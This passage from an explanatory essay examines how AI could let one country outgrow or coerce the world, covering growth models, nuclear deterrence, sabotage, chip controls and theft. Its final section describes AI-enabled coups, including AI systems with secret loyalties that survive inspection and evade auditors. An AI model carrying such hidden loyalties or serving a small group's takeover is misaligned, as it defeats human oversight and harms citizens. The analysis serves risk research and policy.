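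Countries also start with different levels of output. A country with an eighth of its rival's output needs three extra doublings to catch up, so it would need a three-year head start even if output doubled every year.

A difference in growth rates can affect the result more than the head start does. Suppose the leader starts four times as large as its rival and doubles every year, while the rival doubles every 18 months. The ratio between them then doubles every three years, so after six years the leader is 16 times as large. If the rival can copy the leader's methods and doubles every nine months instead, it catches up in six years.

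### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might not need to conquer anyone if it could outgrow everyone. Forethought considers what happens if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. In its simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, k is a constant and t is time. Suppose one country has 60% of world output and another has the remaining 40%, and they neither trade nor share technology. The larger one grows 1.5 times as fast at first. By the time its output has risen tenfold, the smaller country's has risen only 2.5-fold, and the larger one produces 86% of the total. After it has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

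The result depends on growth continuing to accelerate. In Binder's input-output model, production methods never improve and a large economy grows no faster than a small one, so their shares of world output would stay the same. Outgrowing the world therefore requires new technology as well as more factories.

Trade makes it harder for one country to turn a technological lead into dominance by outgrowing the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded with one another, they would be the larger economy and would grow faster. A country or group of countries therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and the United States and its allies together already produce that much.

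The United States might also achieve dominance alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought suggests that a similar gain from AI would give the United States about 70% of world output. This estimate must multiply the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight, because multiplying the current American share of 25% by eight would give 200%. The ratio is now about one third, and eight times that is about 2.7, which corresponds to a 73% share.

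No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. But a leader with more than half of world output could survive a break in trade better than its rivals. If cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have most of what remained. It could therefore demand trade deals that preserved its lead, or withdraw from trade gradually.

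The objection that Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy what a leader has to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. An AI's customers can train their own models on its answers, and they can take robots and chips apart to copy them.

The leader's own companies would probably spread the technology too. An American AI needs factories and workers to be useful, and most of those are abroad. It could direct German workers to build better robots using German machines, and the new robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making some of their most profitable sales.

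One commenter in the forum discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks leaks will largely stop once AI does the research, because no human researchers would know the secrets and no human spy could join a company made up of AI systems. Even a small country could then outgrow the world, if it were months or years ahead and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The claim about leaks is plausible for research secrets, but much less so for products that the country has to sell.

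Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. In the most likely version, a group of democracies would extend today's limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar group. Members might hesitate because, once the group had outgrown everyone else, a majority could split off and outgrow the remaining members, though a shared ideology would reduce that fear.

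Even a country that outgrew all the others could eventually lose its lead, because rivals would catch up when technology stopped improving. It could make the lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be almost impossible to catch. But a country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of that energy, especially if others saw the danger.

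A single company would have a much harder time. Forethought supposes that the company has $1 trillion of robots and factories and nine months before others match its AI. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion of productive capital in that time. With Binder's yearly doubling, catching up would take almost nine years.

### Nuclear weapons against an AI leader

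A country that outgrew its rivals would still face their nuclear weapons, and a larger arsenal of its own would be little help. The American stockpile reached 18,638 weapons by 1960, according to the Department of Energy, while the Soviet Union had far fewer. The United States still couldn't attack safely, because some Soviet weapons would have reached American cities.

AI might weaken this deterrent by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, disrupting the systems that pass on launch orders, or guiding better missile defenses. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, security researchers interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, argue that attacking would still be a massive gamble. The basic stakes would be the same even if a first strike destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, because 30 would remain.

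To keep the chance that any of the 600 warheads got through below 1%, the attacker would need a failure rate below about 1 in 60,000 for each warhead, assuming the failures were independent. In practice, one hidden flaw could let many through together, and nobody could test the whole system realistically in advance.

Such an attack needs more than software. An AI could search existing satellite images quickly, but a much better missile shield would require building interceptors and sensors. Rivals could add decoys, move their launchers more often or build more weapons in the meantime. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could leave rivals too little time to adapt. Rivals could respond quickly by preparing to launch as soon as a warning arrives, but this would increase the risk of accidental war.

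Deterrence works better against invasion than against pressure. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that it "definitely doesn't end the possibility of coercion". No government is likely to start a nuclear war because a rival's factories are growing faster, so a country could become economically dominant without giving anyone a clear moment to retaliate. Cyberattacks can also be too minor to provoke nuclear retaliation, but Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the defenses as much as the attacks.

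### Sabotage, chips and theft

Rivals might act before a leader becomes too strong. Some strategists expect states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage, which could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data center. A government that feared permanent defeat would have a strong reason to carry out the threat.

Rivals can stop the leader only if they know when to act. In the late 1940s, Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, and in 1949 American intelligence still considered 1953 the most likely date. The United States had four years to stop the Soviet program and didn't know how little time was left. AI research may be even easier to hide, since it can speed up inside a data center that looks the same from outside. An industrial build-up would be easy to see, but by then the leader might have the software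 it needed to defend itself.

Sabotage might also not change who wins. Destroying a training run delays the leader by weeks or months, though that may be enough for a rival to overtake it. Destroying the chips would delay the leader longer, but would mean attacking a major power on its own territory.

Controlling materials is a less violent check on rivals. During and after the war, the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. The Soviet Union responded by mining uranium in Czechoslovakia, East Germany and its own territory. The shortage delayed the Soviet bomb but did not prevent it. Advanced chips are harder to replace than uranium ore because making them requires rare skills and machines as well as materials. Davidson and colleagues estimate that building a new chip factory takes years, which could be longer than a software explosion would last.

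Limits on chips also reduce what a thief can do with a stolen model. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, including Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet program a year or two, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A stolen AI model works immediately, but a country with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies.

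Governments can also restrict access to models directly. According to Binder, the US government temporarily put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under export controls days after its release in 2026 because of its strong hacking abilities. Such controls slow foreign users, but a rival can still steal the model or develop its own.

An agreement might remove the need for these measures, but it would face the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. AI is also harder to inspect than uranium plants, because the same data center can serve customers one day and design weapons the next. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes the argument that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI of human-level generality. One alternative it presents is an "AI cartel" that would keep military uses separate from civilian ones.

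### Taking over a state from inside

Dominating other countries would take years of building, but a small group could take over its own country with the weapons and institutions that already exist. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try. They think such a takeover could happen even in an established democracy.

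Today a coup can fail because soldiers and officials refuse to take part. AI that surpassed the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design could take over much of their work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers:

- A head of state or company could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that one leader.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that survives inspection and continues when the army or government adopts them.
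- A few people could keep the most powerful abilities for themselves, while courts, legislators and rival agencies had nothing comparable.

The first two dangers depend on how far a government has automated. Where people still operate the weapons, an AI can help a plotter choose whom to approach and what to promise, but those people still have to agree. If the army relies on AI-controlled drones, whoever controls the AI may need hardly anyone's agreement. Replacing a few critical military units would take far fewer machines than replacing a country's industrial workforce.

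Secret loyalties could matter sooner, because they can spread through ordinary software purchases. The conspirators would have to hide them from colleagues, auditors and other AI systems, and a single discovery could expose the whole plot. Nobody knows how reliably inspectors could find a loyalty that its creator had concealed.

Binder describes a slower way in which citizens could lose power. Governments have long needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given people some power over their rulers. If machines fill both roles, every state could come to resemble one that lives on oil money and can ignore its population. This could happen without a coup, though it would make one easier.

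In the early nuclear program, the Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs and the Air Force had the aircraft, so neither could launch an atomic attack alone. A similar check would be useful for AI, and a state could create one by requiring several independent bodies to approve changes to military systems and giving each of them access to equally capable models. But the nuclear arrangement slowed war planning, and a government that feared a rival's AI would be tempted to remove similar divisions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, which would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide when they refuse orders.

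A coup in the leading country could also remove one of the main obstacles to that country outgrowing the rest of the world. Forethought doubts that an open society would make the effort needed to stop its technology from spreading, since its companies want foreign customers and many of its citizens would object to impoverishing friendly countries. A small group running the government with obedient AI could overrule them, though it would still face foreign nuclear weapons.
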